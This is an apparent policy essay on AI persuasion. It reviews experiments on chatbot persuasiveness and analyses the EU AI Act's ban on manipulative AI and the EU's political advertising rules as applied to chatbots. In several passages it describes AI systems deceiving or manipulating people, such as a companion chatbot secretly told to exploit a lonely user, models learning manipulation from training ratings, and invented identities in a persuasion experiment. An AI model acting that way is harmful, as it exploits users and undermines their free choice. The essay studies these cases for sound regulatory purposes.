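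2. It shifts their vote by 21 percentage points, as in Velez and colleagues' imaginary referendum. The campaign gains 420 votes.
3. Across the whole city, that is a shift of 0.42 points.
4. If the referendum is months away and the effect fades as much as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues (from 12.9 points to 1.9), about 60 of the 420 votes are left. The shift is now 0.06 points.

The city and the 2% figure are hypothetical, and people who agree to debate a chatbot may be easier or harder to persuade than other residents. But the example shows why reach can matter more than skill. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would gain the campaign another 420 votes at first, and so would getting another 2% of the city to start a chat.

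A shift of 0.42 points could still decide a close vote. A campaign can also improve its odds by starting the conversation itself close to polling day, instead of waiting for the topic to come up as Velez and colleagues' chatbot did. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

### Voters, candidates and the missing effects

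People tend to hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about basic income. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views of candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

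Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, points out that these effects were larger than those of traditional video adverts, and that the persuasion again came mostly from relevant facts and evidence. The smaller American result suggests that even a good persuader is less effective where most people have already taken sides. Lin and colleagues also arranged and paid for the conversations, so their results give little indication of how many voters would choose to have one.

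Simon thinks getting people's attention is now harder than persuading them. The costs partly support him. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including what a campaign pays to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is much smaller than one would expect from the low cost of generating text.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) goes further and doubts that AI has surpassed professional persuaders. Linch accepts the results of Hackenburg and colleagues but places current systems between a typical person and a typical professional. Linch's main reason is that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, its influence on the world should be easier to see.

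This disagreement is partly about what persuasion means. Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention, shaping mass opinion and inventing ideologies, none of which a 14-minute chat can test. AI systems could well beat debaters at policy arguments but lose to a good salesperson or diplomat at every other kind of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own study, in which all the persuaders were strangers writing text. A doctor or a friend might do much better, as might a skilled speaker in the same room.

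The absence of visible effects is also weaker evidence than it seems. Velez and colleagues needed thousands of participants and a comparison group to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Without an experiment, nobody would notice if a chatbot provider shifted its users' views by that much, and journalists or pollsters could easily miss a shift several times larger. Linch argues that experiments may understate what AI can do because researchers tend to test older models and ethics rules stop them from letting a system lie freely. The invented identities in the Zurich experiment show how easily a less scrupulous persuader could use such lies.

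The experiments and the doubts about them are compatible. Strong evidence shows that AI systems are better than expert humans at changing strangers' views of a policy in a text conversation, but there is much less reason to think that they are changing many people's politics in everyday use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% were requests for voting recommendations.

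### What a threshold must specify

Suppose a regulator decided that an AI system is superhuman if it persuades people at least 3 points more than human experts do. The table applies this invented rule to the results of Hackenburg and colleagues. For donations, a point is a penny of the £1 bonus.

| Reference humans | Setting | Outcome | Time of measurement | AI's lead | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
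| Elite debaters | Text, no limits on the AI | Attitude | Same day | 4.6 | Yes |
| Coached debaters | Text, AI held to human length and speed | Attitude | Same day | 0.0 | No |
| All human groups together | Text, no limits on the AI | Attitude | 5 to 10 months later | 1.5 | No |
| Professional canvassers | Text, no limits on the AI | Donation | Same day | 14.7 | Yes |
| Professional canvassers | Text, no limits on the AI | New donation | About 4.5 months later | 1.4 (not significant) | No |

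A rule that left out any of these details would let a developer choose the test that its model fails. The regulator would have to specify which humans the AI is compared with and how much preparation they get, because the AI's lead over random members of the public was nearly twice its lead over debaters. There is a good argument for a test setting that leaves the AI unrestricted, since no deployer would slow its own system down to human speed.

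Which outcome to measure, and when, depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. A same-day donation is the right measure for a fundraising chatbot or a scam, because the money is gone once someone has paid. A rule about public opinion should be based on attitudes weeks or months later, or on polling day. By that stage human persuaders in the study had no detectable effect, so a rule based only on the AI's lead over them could make a small remaining influence look like a large relative advantage. It would be sensible to require a minimum absolute effect as well.

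A threshold of this kind describes a model, but the harm also depends on how a deployer uses it. Velez and colleagues' chatbot ran on models that could shift views on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in a direct conversation, but it had almost no effect when it had to be discreet. To judge the risk of a particular service, a regulator would also need to know how many people it reaches, how often it raises the subject, and what instructions the deployer has given it. Outsiders could check some of this by sending a chatbot the same questions at regular intervals and seeing whether its answers begin to favour one side.

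## The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, bans some manipulative AI systems. To apply the ban, a regulator has to establish what technique a system uses, whether it distorts people's decisions, and how much harm is likely to follow. The ban doesn't depend on whether the system uses a psychological profile or persuades people better than a human could. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two.

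### The wording of the two prohibitions

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of Article 5. Point (a) protects everyone from certain techniques. An AI system falls under it only if it meets four conditions:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. **Objective or effect.** The techniques either aim to distort someone's behaviour materially or have that effect.
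3. **Impaired decision.** They do so by appreciably reducing the person's ability to make an informed decision, and the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. **Significant harm.** The result causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Point (b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", distort that person's behaviour, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Both points apply to the company that puts the system on the market and to the deployer.

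The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The main guide to them is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Which techniques count

Subliminal techniques influence people without their conscious awareness. The European Commission's examples include an image flashed too briefly to notice and a spoken message masked by other sounds. The Commission also includes misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. It describes subliminal influence as leaving a person unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions. Read literally, that description could cover most ranked feeds.

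The Commission interprets manipulative techniques as those that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The person may be fully aware of the attempt but unable to resist it, so the legal concept is wider than Susser and colleagues' "hidden influence".

The Commission does not read the word "purposefully" as requiring a person to intend the manipulation. The ban could apply to a system that learned to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulative answers earned better ratings during training. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent significant harm.

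Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. The Commission is more lenient about a language model's accidental errors if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. Labelling a chatbot as AI reduces the risk of deception but doesn't exempt the chatbot from the ban.

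The invented identities in the Zurich experiment would probably count as a deceptive technique. That alone would not have made the experiment illegal under Article 5, since a changed opinion in an online debate is unlikely to be a significant harm.

### Distorted behaviour and impaired decisions

A material distortion has to be substantial. To explain how a regulator could establish one, the European Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which a regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The law defines the average consumer as someone who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A regulator doesn't have to prove that some percentage of real customers changed their minds, so it could avoid the very large trials needed to detect a small effect of tailoring.

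The average person is a poor standard for judging persuasion tailored to someone's profile. A message written to sway someone who dreads being abandoned may just seem odd to everyone else. The Commission acknowledges this and allows regulators to consider a specific person's point of view when the manipulation is highly personalized.

The Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. The last requirement is demanding, because someone can compare two phone contracts well without knowing how a chatbot's wording is affecting the choice. It would be unreasonable to treat every such choice as impaired. The impairment must be "appreciable", and a regulator has to decide where to draw that line.

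### What counts as significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can also accumulate. The European Commission describes a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addictive behaviour, which could lead to harms including suicide.

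The Commission also says that the effects on individuals must always be significant, so a large number of victims can't fully make up for a small loss to each. A chatbot that manipulated a million people into wasting €10 each might therefore fall outside the ban, even though they would lose €10 million in total.

Regulators can act before any harm has happened if it is reasonably likely. They should ask whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and what either did to prevent it. A provider is not responsible for a user's depression caused by events in the user's life that the provider could not have known about.

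The ban does not cover manipulation that causes no significant harm, even if it is deliberate. The Commission's examples include a companion app that seems human to keep users engaged but is unlikely to cause unhealthy dependency. The Commission also exempts a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort.

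### Whose vulnerabilities the law protects

Although point (b) refers to "any" vulnerability, it covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Age covers children and older people, and disability includes long-term mental impairments as well as physical ones. A specific social or economic situation might be extreme poverty, membership of an ethnic or religious minority, or a temporary condition such as unemployment or heavy debt. The European Commission's examples include using postcodes to advertise predatory loans to people in financial trouble.

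A regulator applying point (b) doesn't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that the people covered by point (b) are already less able to protect themselves.

The vulnerabilities listed in point (b) do not include loneliness or personality traits. The Commission reasons that loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation because anyone can be lonely, but it adds that exploiting loneliness may fall under point (a). Exploiting an anxious temperament would not by itself bring a chatbot under point (b), although exploiting a disabling anxiety disorder might.

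### Personalization, advertising and lawful persuasion

The European Commission lists "personalised manipulation" among its examples of manipulative techniques. In this example, a system either writes highly persuasive messages based on someone's personal data or exploits their vulnerabilities, "to a point of creating significant harm". Tailoring a message is therefore not enough on its own to fit the example. The example also gives no way to tell a manipulative tailored message from an acceptable one before any harm is likely.

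According to the Act's preamble, advertising is not inherently manipulative. The Commission adds that advertisers can use AI to tailor content to people's preferences if they don't use the prohibited techniques or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Complying with data protection and consumer law counts in an advertiser's favour.

In the Commission's view, a lawful persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but explains the system's objectives and how it works, gives accurate information, and leaves people free to evaluate it. The Commission also expects persuasion to benefit both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

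In two of its examples, a company infers customers' emotions. This counts as persuasion when customers know about it and the aim is to give them better support, but as manipulation when the company does it secretly so that it can offer higher prices when someone is most likely to buy. The examples differ in secrecy and in who benefits, which suggests that disclosing a profile would help a deployer's case but would not always be enough.

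Few human salespeople would meet the Commission's full description of lawful persuasion. A chatbot that does not meet it, for example because it does not disclose its objectives, breaks Article 5 only if it also satisfies all the conditions of point (a) or (b).

### Two chatbots put to the test

Suppose a companion chatbot infers from a 40-year-old man's late-night messages that he is lonely. His free trial is about to end, and the chatbot tells him how much it would miss him if he didn't subscribe for €15 a month. The deployer has secretly instructed it to make this appeal when users seem loneliest.

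In a second case, a campaign's chatbot infers that a voter cares most about loyalty and tradition. It has a stock of accurate arguments and chooses the ones that fit these values. The voter finds them convincing and switches to the campaign's candidate.

| Element | The lonely subscriber | The persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| **Technique** | Probably passes, because the chatbot secretly exploits an emotional weakness | Doubtful, because the arguments are true, though hiding the profile counts against the campaign |
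| **Objective or effect** | Probably passes, because the instructions reveal the aim | Doubtful, because the campaign aims to change a vote but not necessarily to distort behaviour |
| **Impaired decision** | Arguable, because he knows the price but not why the appeal came when it did | Probably fails, because the voter can examine the reasons |
| **Significant harm** | Fails if the only loss is €15 a month | Probably fails |
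| **Listed vulnerability, for point (b)** | Fails, because loneliness is not listed | Fails, because values are not listed |
| **Likely result under Article 5** | Legal | Legal |

Whether the ban applies to the subscriber's case depends mostly on harm. If the chatbot made him so dependent that he withdrew from his friends and became seriously ill, and the company could have foreseen this, point (a) might apply. If he were 15 years old or deeply in debt, point (b) could apply as well, but a regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it may be a better way to challenge an ordinary subscription sold by exploiting the buyer's loneliness.

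The European Commission notes that, under EU consumer law, accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions. A campaign chatbot that praised a tax cut and deliberately hid its cost might therefore be manipulative without telling a lie. It is much harder to condemn a chatbot for choosing the arguments that matter most to a listener, since people do the same when they argue with someone they know.

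A manipulated vote also fits poorly into the Commission's categories of harm, which are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Broader damage to society can add to these harms, but a person manipulated into voting for a different lawful candidate may suffer none of them. Cohen (2023) argues in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* that manipulation harms voters by depriving them of the authorship of their vote. On that view, covert manipulation could harm voters even if the candidate they chose turned out to be good for them.

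### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the wording of points (a) and (b) unchanged. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the amendment responds to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

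The Commission had reviewed the list of prohibited practices two months before the amendment. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most of the member states present at a consultation saw no need for changes. They had little evidence to judge by. The prohibitions had applied since February 2025, but the enforcement rules would not apply until 2 August 2026, and countries were still choosing the authorities responsible.

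No regulator or court appears to have announced a decision under point (a) or (b) by early December 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI labs as the first test of enforcement. People and organizations can now use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to submit complaints about AI systems under the exclusive authority of the Commission's AI Office. National authorities are responsible for most other systems.

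Regulators have had more success with older laws. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organization and a law clinic at Sciences Po, describes a €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did too little to check users' ages. To make these findings, it did not have to decide whether Replika had manipulated anyone.

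### Hidden content and hidden intent

Cohen criticized the Commission's 2021 draft, which banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups vulnerable because of age or disability. She objected first that "subliminal" is highly ambiguous and directs attention to stimuli people can't perceive. She argued that the greater danger is that machine learning can find a particular person's weaknesses and tailor an appeal to them, even if the person can see every word.

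Cohen used the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between hidden content and hidden intent. If a tobacco company pays influencers to include cigarettes in their posts, teenagers can see the cigarettes but may not realize that someone is trying to make them smoke. A ban on subliminal images would not cover these posts.

Her second objection was that the draft treated only certain groups as vulnerable. With enough data, a company can find weaknesses in almost anyone and exploit them in private, which makes the practice harder to expose. Many people know why shops charge €9.99 because the public sees the same prices and can discuss them, but a message written for one person gets no such scrutiny.

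The final Act addresses some of these objections. Lawmakers added manipulative and deceptive techniques to point (a), and social and economic situations to point (b). The ambiguity of "subliminal" now matters less, because a regulator can argue that a visible message is manipulative. The Commission also accepts that individual weaknesses outside the list in point (b) can count under point (a). But point (b) still protects people as members of groups, and a regulator who relies on point (a) has to prove that a decision was impaired.

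### Proposals for clearer definitions

Matija Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman proposed more precise terms in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, while lawmakers were still negotiating the text. They defined subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques by considering incentives, intent and covertness, three of the features that Carroll and colleagues had used to describe manipulation. They also recommended several wider changes:

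- **Psychometric profiles.** The Act should protect a person's full psychometric profile. Parliament's 2023 version of point (b) mentioned known or predicted personality traits, but the final version does not.
- **Preferences.** The Act should cover changes in what people want as well as in what they do, because preferences and behaviour affect each other.
- **Individuals and groups.** Lawmakers should distinguish between exploiting one person and exploiting a group, because each needs a different policy.
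- **Informed decisions.** A decision is informed if the person understands the information, the information is accurate, nobody has manipulated the person, and the person understands the AI system's influence.

Extending the ban to cover psychometric profiles would protect people whose personality makes them easy to exploit. But a rule against any use of such profiles would also stop a tutor from using one to help a nervous student.

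The proposal on preferences would help with a chatbot that slowly changes a person's tastes without causing any one bad decision, but regulators would find such a change even harder to prove because tastes also change for ordinary reasons. The definition of an informed decision requires the absence of manipulation, while point (a) uses an impaired decision to identify the manipulation it bans, so combining the two would be circular.

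### Proving harm to one person

Experiments can show that a system changes people's decisions on average without showing whose decisions it changed. Suppose 50 out of 100 people would vote for a policy anyway, and 71 vote for it after talking to a chatbot, which is the size of the shift Velez and colleagues found in their imaginary referendum. At least 21 people voted differently because of the chatbot, but nobody can tell which of the 71 supporters they are.

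The same problem affects harm. Even if users of a companion app are more likely to become depressed, some of those who do would have become depressed without it. Article 5 lets regulators act on harm that is reasonably likely, so they can use evidence about groups. They still have to show that the harm to individuals would be significant and would plausibly result from the distorted behaviour.

BEUC argues that the harm requirement often excludes psychological damage, and it wants the Act to recognize emotional manipulation and dependency explicitly. The Commission's guidelines do include psychological harm, so the difficulty lies more in proving that harm than in the scope of the ban. The Commission acknowledges that psychological harm is harder to measure and may take time to appear.

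### The case for a narrow ban

The European Commission wants Article 5 interpreted narrowly because violations seriously interfere with people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. A ban on every technique that exploits a bias could also cover helpful uses, such as a chatbot that uses peer pressure to help someone stop smoking or a simulated scam that teaches employees to recognize real ones. A ban on tailoring true political arguments would require officials to judge how campaigns may address voters.

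Other laws can deal with less serious harm. Consumer law covers misleading and aggressive sales practices, data protection law restricts the use of personal information, and the EU has separate rules for political adverts. When the Commission considers extending Article 5, it therefore asks whether a new practice is missing from the list and whether other EU laws leave a gap.

This is a good argument for reserving the largest fines for serious cases, but it depends on the other laws working. BEUC doubts that they do because it considers the main consumer directive outdated for digital services. A narrow Article 5 also leaves most persuasion tailored to people's profiles legal, including some that many people would object to if they knew about it.

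### What an inspector could check

An inspector with access to a company's records could establish with reasonable confidence whether several elements of the ban are met. Other elements depend on what a person understood or would otherwise have decided.

| Element | What records could show | What would still need a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Technique** | The system's instructions, the profile it received, its conversations and any false claims | Whether the person noticed the influence and could resist it |
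| **Objective** | The deployer's instructions, internal messages and sales targets | Very little if the instructions are explicit, but more if the system learned the behaviour in training |
| **Effect and impaired decision** | Results of experiments that compared different versions of the system | What the person understood and what they would have decided otherwise |
| **Significant harm** | Payments, debts, medical records and the company's own risk assessments | How severe any psychological harm was and what caused it |
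| **Listed vulnerability** | Age, and sometimes disability, debt or unemployment | Whether the system exploited the vulnerability or merely served someone who had it |

The objective is often the easiest element to prove. If a deployer tells a chatbot to offer subscriptions to people when they seem loneliest, the instruction is in writing. The effect is harder to prove because the regulator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot. Under the average-person standard, the regulator doesn't have to examine a particular customer's mind, but still has to decide how an imaginary customer would have reacted.

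The 2026 amendment on intimate images shows how lawmakers can rely more on this kind of evidence. A provider breaks the new rule if its system is intended to make the banned images, or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector can test much of this by running the system and doesn't have to prove that anyone's decision was impaired or that a particular victim suffered significant harm.

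Persuasion is hard to regulate because the same sentence can help one person and exploit another. But a rule could still target something that appears in the records, such as an instruction to use a customer's inferred weakness to sell a product. An inspector could then find a violation without proving what the customer was thinking.

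## The European rules on targeted political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires some persuaders to record whom they targeted and why, and to show the public what they did. It covers political adverts in every medium, including posters and search results, and limits the use of personal data in online ones. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Although lawmakers wrote it for adverts, it gives regulators a detailed model to try out on a persuasive chatbot.

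### What counts as political advertising

A message counts as political advertising if a party, candidate, elected official or campaign group publishes it, or pays someone else to publish it, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law.

A supermarket's advert for cheap bread is not political, but it probably would be if the supermarket ran it to defeat a planned tax on bread. Regulators decide by looking at features such as the advert's content, sponsor, timing and audience. They don't have to show that it changed anyone's mind or caused significant harm, so these rules are much easier to apply than the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

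The Regulation does not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity. It also exempts official information about how to vote, and journalism that no third party has paid for.

### Who has to act

Suppose a party hires an agency to place an advert on a news website. As the sponsor, the party must truthfully declare that the advert is political and give the agency and the website the information they need.

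The agency is a provider of political advertising services. It must ask for the party's declaration, keep records of the advert, its price and the source of the money for seven years, and pass the details on. It doesn't have to investigate the declaration, but it must ask for a correction if the declaration is obviously wrong.

The website is the publisher and attaches the disclosures. If information is missing and the website can't promptly obtain it, it must take the advert down. The "controller", a term from data protection law for whoever decides how to use personal data, has separate duties. The party, the agency and the website may all be controllers of the same advert.

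### The label and the notice

The publisher must label the advert as political, name the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls that sponsor, and identify the election or law concerned. The label must also state whether anyone used personal data to target or deliver the advert, and direct readers to a longer transparency notice, for example through a QR code on a poster.

In the notice, people can find the sponsor's contact details, the amount paid, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from inside the EU. If the advert was targeted, the notice must also cover:

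- the groups targeted and the parameters that defined them
- the categories of personal data used
- the goals and logic of the targeting, including the reasons for choosing those parameters
- any use of AI to target or deliver the advert
- the number of people who received it.

The duty to give reasons fills the gap in the EU's general rules that Matz and colleagues' beauty adverts illustrate. A party that targeted people who liked "Stargate" would have to explain that it treated liking it as a sign of introversion.

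However, it isn't clear that the party would have to explain why it had written a quiet advert for introverts and a loud one for extraverts. The Regulation defines targeting techniques as ways of using personal data to address an advert only to certain people, or to exclude them. That definition fits microtargeting well, but it doesn't mention changing the content to suit the recipient.

### Limits on personal data

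A controller may use personal data to target or deliver an online political advert only under three conditions:

1. The controller collected the data from the person concerned.
2. The person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The technique does not involve profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, ethnicity, health or sexual orientation.

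Kogan's data on his app users' friends would have failed the first two conditions, because those friends never dealt with him. The third condition also covers inferences, so a campaign that uses someone's shopping habits to classify them as religious is profiling with sensitive data even if the guess is wrong.

Personality traits are not on the list of sensitive data, so a party could still target introverts who agreed to this. Many people might refuse, as half of Kogan's survey participants did when his app first asked for their Facebook data. An online service must offer anyone who refuses an equivalent version without political adverts.

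Parties can write to their members and subscribers without meeting these conditions if they don't use personal data to choose who receives which message. Nobody may target people known to be at least a year below the voting age.

Controllers must also keep records of the techniques and parameters they used, publish a plain-language policy on targeting, and assess the risks to people's rights every year. Countries can fine sponsors and providers up to 6% of their annual income or worldwide turnover for breaching the transparency rules. Data protection authorities enforce the limits on personal data and can impose their own fines.

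### Who can inspect the adverts

The Regulation provides for a public repository of online political adverts and their notices, which anyone will be able to search on a single website. The largest platforms must make each advert available there from the moment they publish it, and smaller online publishers have 72 hours to do so. Entries stay available for seven years after an advert last appears, compared with one year in the archives required by the Digital Services Act.

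Journalists, approved researchers, civil society organizations, election observers and political actors can also request records directly, including details of the targeting. They should normally receive an answer within a month. Larger companies must give national authorities the information they demand within eight working days, or within 48 hours in the last month before a vote.

A pilot version of the repository launched on 12 October 2026, a year after the law took full effect, according to the European Commission's page *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that publishers can use the pilot voluntarily. Their obligations will begin when the full version opens, and the Commission has not set a date for that.

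### Meta and Google leave the market

By then, major platforms had stopped carrying much of the advertising the repository was meant to hold. Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue adverts in the EU on 6 October 2025, four days before the law applied in full. Google stopped serving political adverts in the EU at about the same time, and TikTok has banned them worldwide since 2019.

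In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed its decision on "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty". Its main example was the restrictions on targeting and delivery, which it saw as a threat to personalized advertising. Meta could have built a more limited product, but said this would not work for advertisers and might still break the law.

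Meta had less reason to object to disclosure in principle, because since 2018 it had required political advertisers to prove their identity and had published information about their spending and targeting. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political adverts, therefore argues that lawmakers tried to do too much. The group believes the platforms would probably have stayed if the law had covered only transparency and the verification of advertisers. Meta's explanation supports this, though Meta has an interest in blaming the rules that most threaten its business.

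Dachwitz, in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), holds the companies responsible, arguing that they could have complied but made a calculated decision to ban the adverts. If Who Targets Me is right, a regulator could avoid a similar withdrawal by separating disclosure from limits on data. But the companies might have responded the same way to a narrower law if they were mainly trying to pressure lawmakers.

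### How campaigns adapted

Before three German state elections in September 2026, Dachwitz asked campaigners how they were coping (*Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, 2026). They had moved money into events, posters, regional newspapers and better content for their own accounts. One observer counted 40,000 more posters in Saxony-Anhalt than at the previous election, partly because new parties were standing. Many campaigners missed being able to reach voters in a single constituency, and some missed reaching people beyond their usual followers.

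Who Targets Me argues that the withdrawal helped the far-right AfD. Parties and other political actors in Germany spent about €14 million on online adverts in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for only 2.75% of spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The withdrawal removed a tool that the Greens had used much more than the AfD, but the spending figures don't measure how many votes the adverts would have won, and the AfD's rivals could spend the money elsewhere.

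Some political adverts have also got past the platforms' bans. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians' adverts still running in September 2026, although Meta rejected them once it knew about them. Tech Policy Press' *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation* describes research in which Google's checks on advertisers' identities worked better. The researchers found only one advertiser breaking Google's ban, with 15 adverts.

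Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found systemic failures in how social media platforms enforced their rules during the campaign for Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. Liberties, a civil liberties group, has published a series of reports on Hungary's online political advertising market, the third of which is *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026). The first found that platforms systematically failed to classify political adverts as political, which made campaigning less transparent. An advert that evades a ban because it is misclassified can reach voters without the label and notice that the law requires.

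### Little enforcement so far

The Commission must evaluate the Regulation within two years of each European Parliament election. Read literally, this requirement made the first report due in June 2026, but the Commission's public summary of its work does not mention one. In *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026), the Commission invited interested groups to a meeting on 4 November to discuss early experience with the rules and ways to make compliance easier. Germany had still not passed its implementing law two months earlier.

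The most prominent recent decisions on political targeting relied on an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Rijo (2026), in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting*, reports that on 24 September 2026 the Berlin authorities found that four parties had broken this law by targeting Facebook users by political interest. The parties ran the adverts in 2021, so voters learned of the violation five years later, too late to take it into account.

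### Small campaigns, vague scope and lost speech

Local politicians in Ireland complain about the paperwork. *Transparency rules around political advertising in Ireland* (WorldbyStorm, 2026) quotes an Irish Independent report that any advert they place must show its cost and carry a QR code. The newspaper also reported fears that the rules could affect adverts in local newsletters and charity calendars.

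The Regulation exempts the smallest businesses from keeping the records if advertising is only a marginal part of their work, and it gives them more time to answer regulators. A printed leaflet can contain its own notice, so it doesn't need a website. But even a €50 advert in a parish newsletter needs a label and a notice, and an exemption for very small sums would be reasonable.

The scope of the rules is a more serious problem because they could cover a charity that campaigns on an issue without supporting any party. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an online encyclopedia entry about the law, reports warnings that the rules could discourage speech about abortion or domestic violence when parliament is considering a related bill. An issue advert must have a clear and substantial link to the bill to count as political, which should protect general awareness campaigns.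 The Commission did not publish guidelines on identifying political adverts until October 2025, three months after Meta announced its withdrawal.

The law does not ban political adverts, and politicians can still post for free. But Dachwitz notes that the platforms' bans also affect civil society organizations. A charity with few followers has lost a cheap way to reach people.

### A chatbot that argues with each voter

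Suppose a party puts a chatbot on its website before an election. A voter tells it that she usually votes Green but is worried about her rent. The chatbot argues that the party's housing plan would cut both rents and emissions, and when she questions the plan's cost, it writes a new argument about the cost.

The Regulation has no rules designed for AI chatbots, but there is a good case that its definition of political advertising includes this chatbot's replies, because it covers messages sent "by any means" on behalf of a party and sets no minimum audience. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), which uses the Regulation's logic in an experiment on disclosure, states instead that the Regulation does not govern AI chatbots.

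Which rules apply then depends on who runs the chatbot. If the party pays a company whose system writes the arguments, the company is probably providing a political advertising service, and the rules on labels and notices apply. A company that only rents out the servers probably isn't, because purely ancillary services are exempt. If the party runs the chatbot itself, the preamble indicates that only the rules on targeting and personal data apply, so the voter might not see a label.

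It is also unclear whether the chatbot uses a targeting technique. Each argument goes to one person and depends on her data, which fits the regulation's wording. But the chatbot will talk to anyone who visits the website, and it uses personal data to decide what to say rather than whom to address.

If using the voter's support for the Greens to choose an argument is not targeting, the party doesn't have to explain how the chatbot chose its arguments. If it is targeting, the party may have to switch the chatbot off, because this looks like profiling based on her political opinions. Her consent would not make it legal, because the Regulation's preamble rules out the GDPR's usual exceptions for sensitive data. The law would then forbid a chatbot to respond to what voters tell it about politics, even though any human canvasser does so.

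The table assumes that a paid company runs the chatbot and that a court treats its tailoring as targeting.

| Duty | Does it work for the chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Label the message as political and name the sponsor | Yes, with a banner above the conversation |
| Disclose the cost and source of funds | Yes for the whole campaign, though a price per message would mean little |
| Obtain consent to use personal data | Yes, before the conversation starts |
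| List the categories of data used | Partly, because nobody knows in advance what the voter will reveal |
| Explain the logic and the reasons for it | Only in general terms, unless the notice changes with every reply |
| Avoid profiling with sensitive data | Hardly, if the chatbot responds to political views |
| Keep records of the techniques used | Yes, by storing the instructions and any profile |
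| Put each advert in the public repository | No, not without publishing private conversations |

The repository causes the greatest difficulty. If 10,000 voters each received seven replies, the company would have 70,000 messages to submit, many of which would make sense only alongside what the voter had written. Publishing them could expose voters' political opinions, which the law is supposed to protect. Removing names would not be enough, since language models can infer a good deal about people from what they write.

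A regulator could require the company to archive what stays the same across conversations: the party's instructions, the model version, the types of personal data the chatbot may use and any facts the party supplied. Researchers could then pose as different voters and compare the answers. They would discover, for example, whether the chatbot promised lower taxes to one voter and higher public spending to another, which neither voter could learn from their own conversation.

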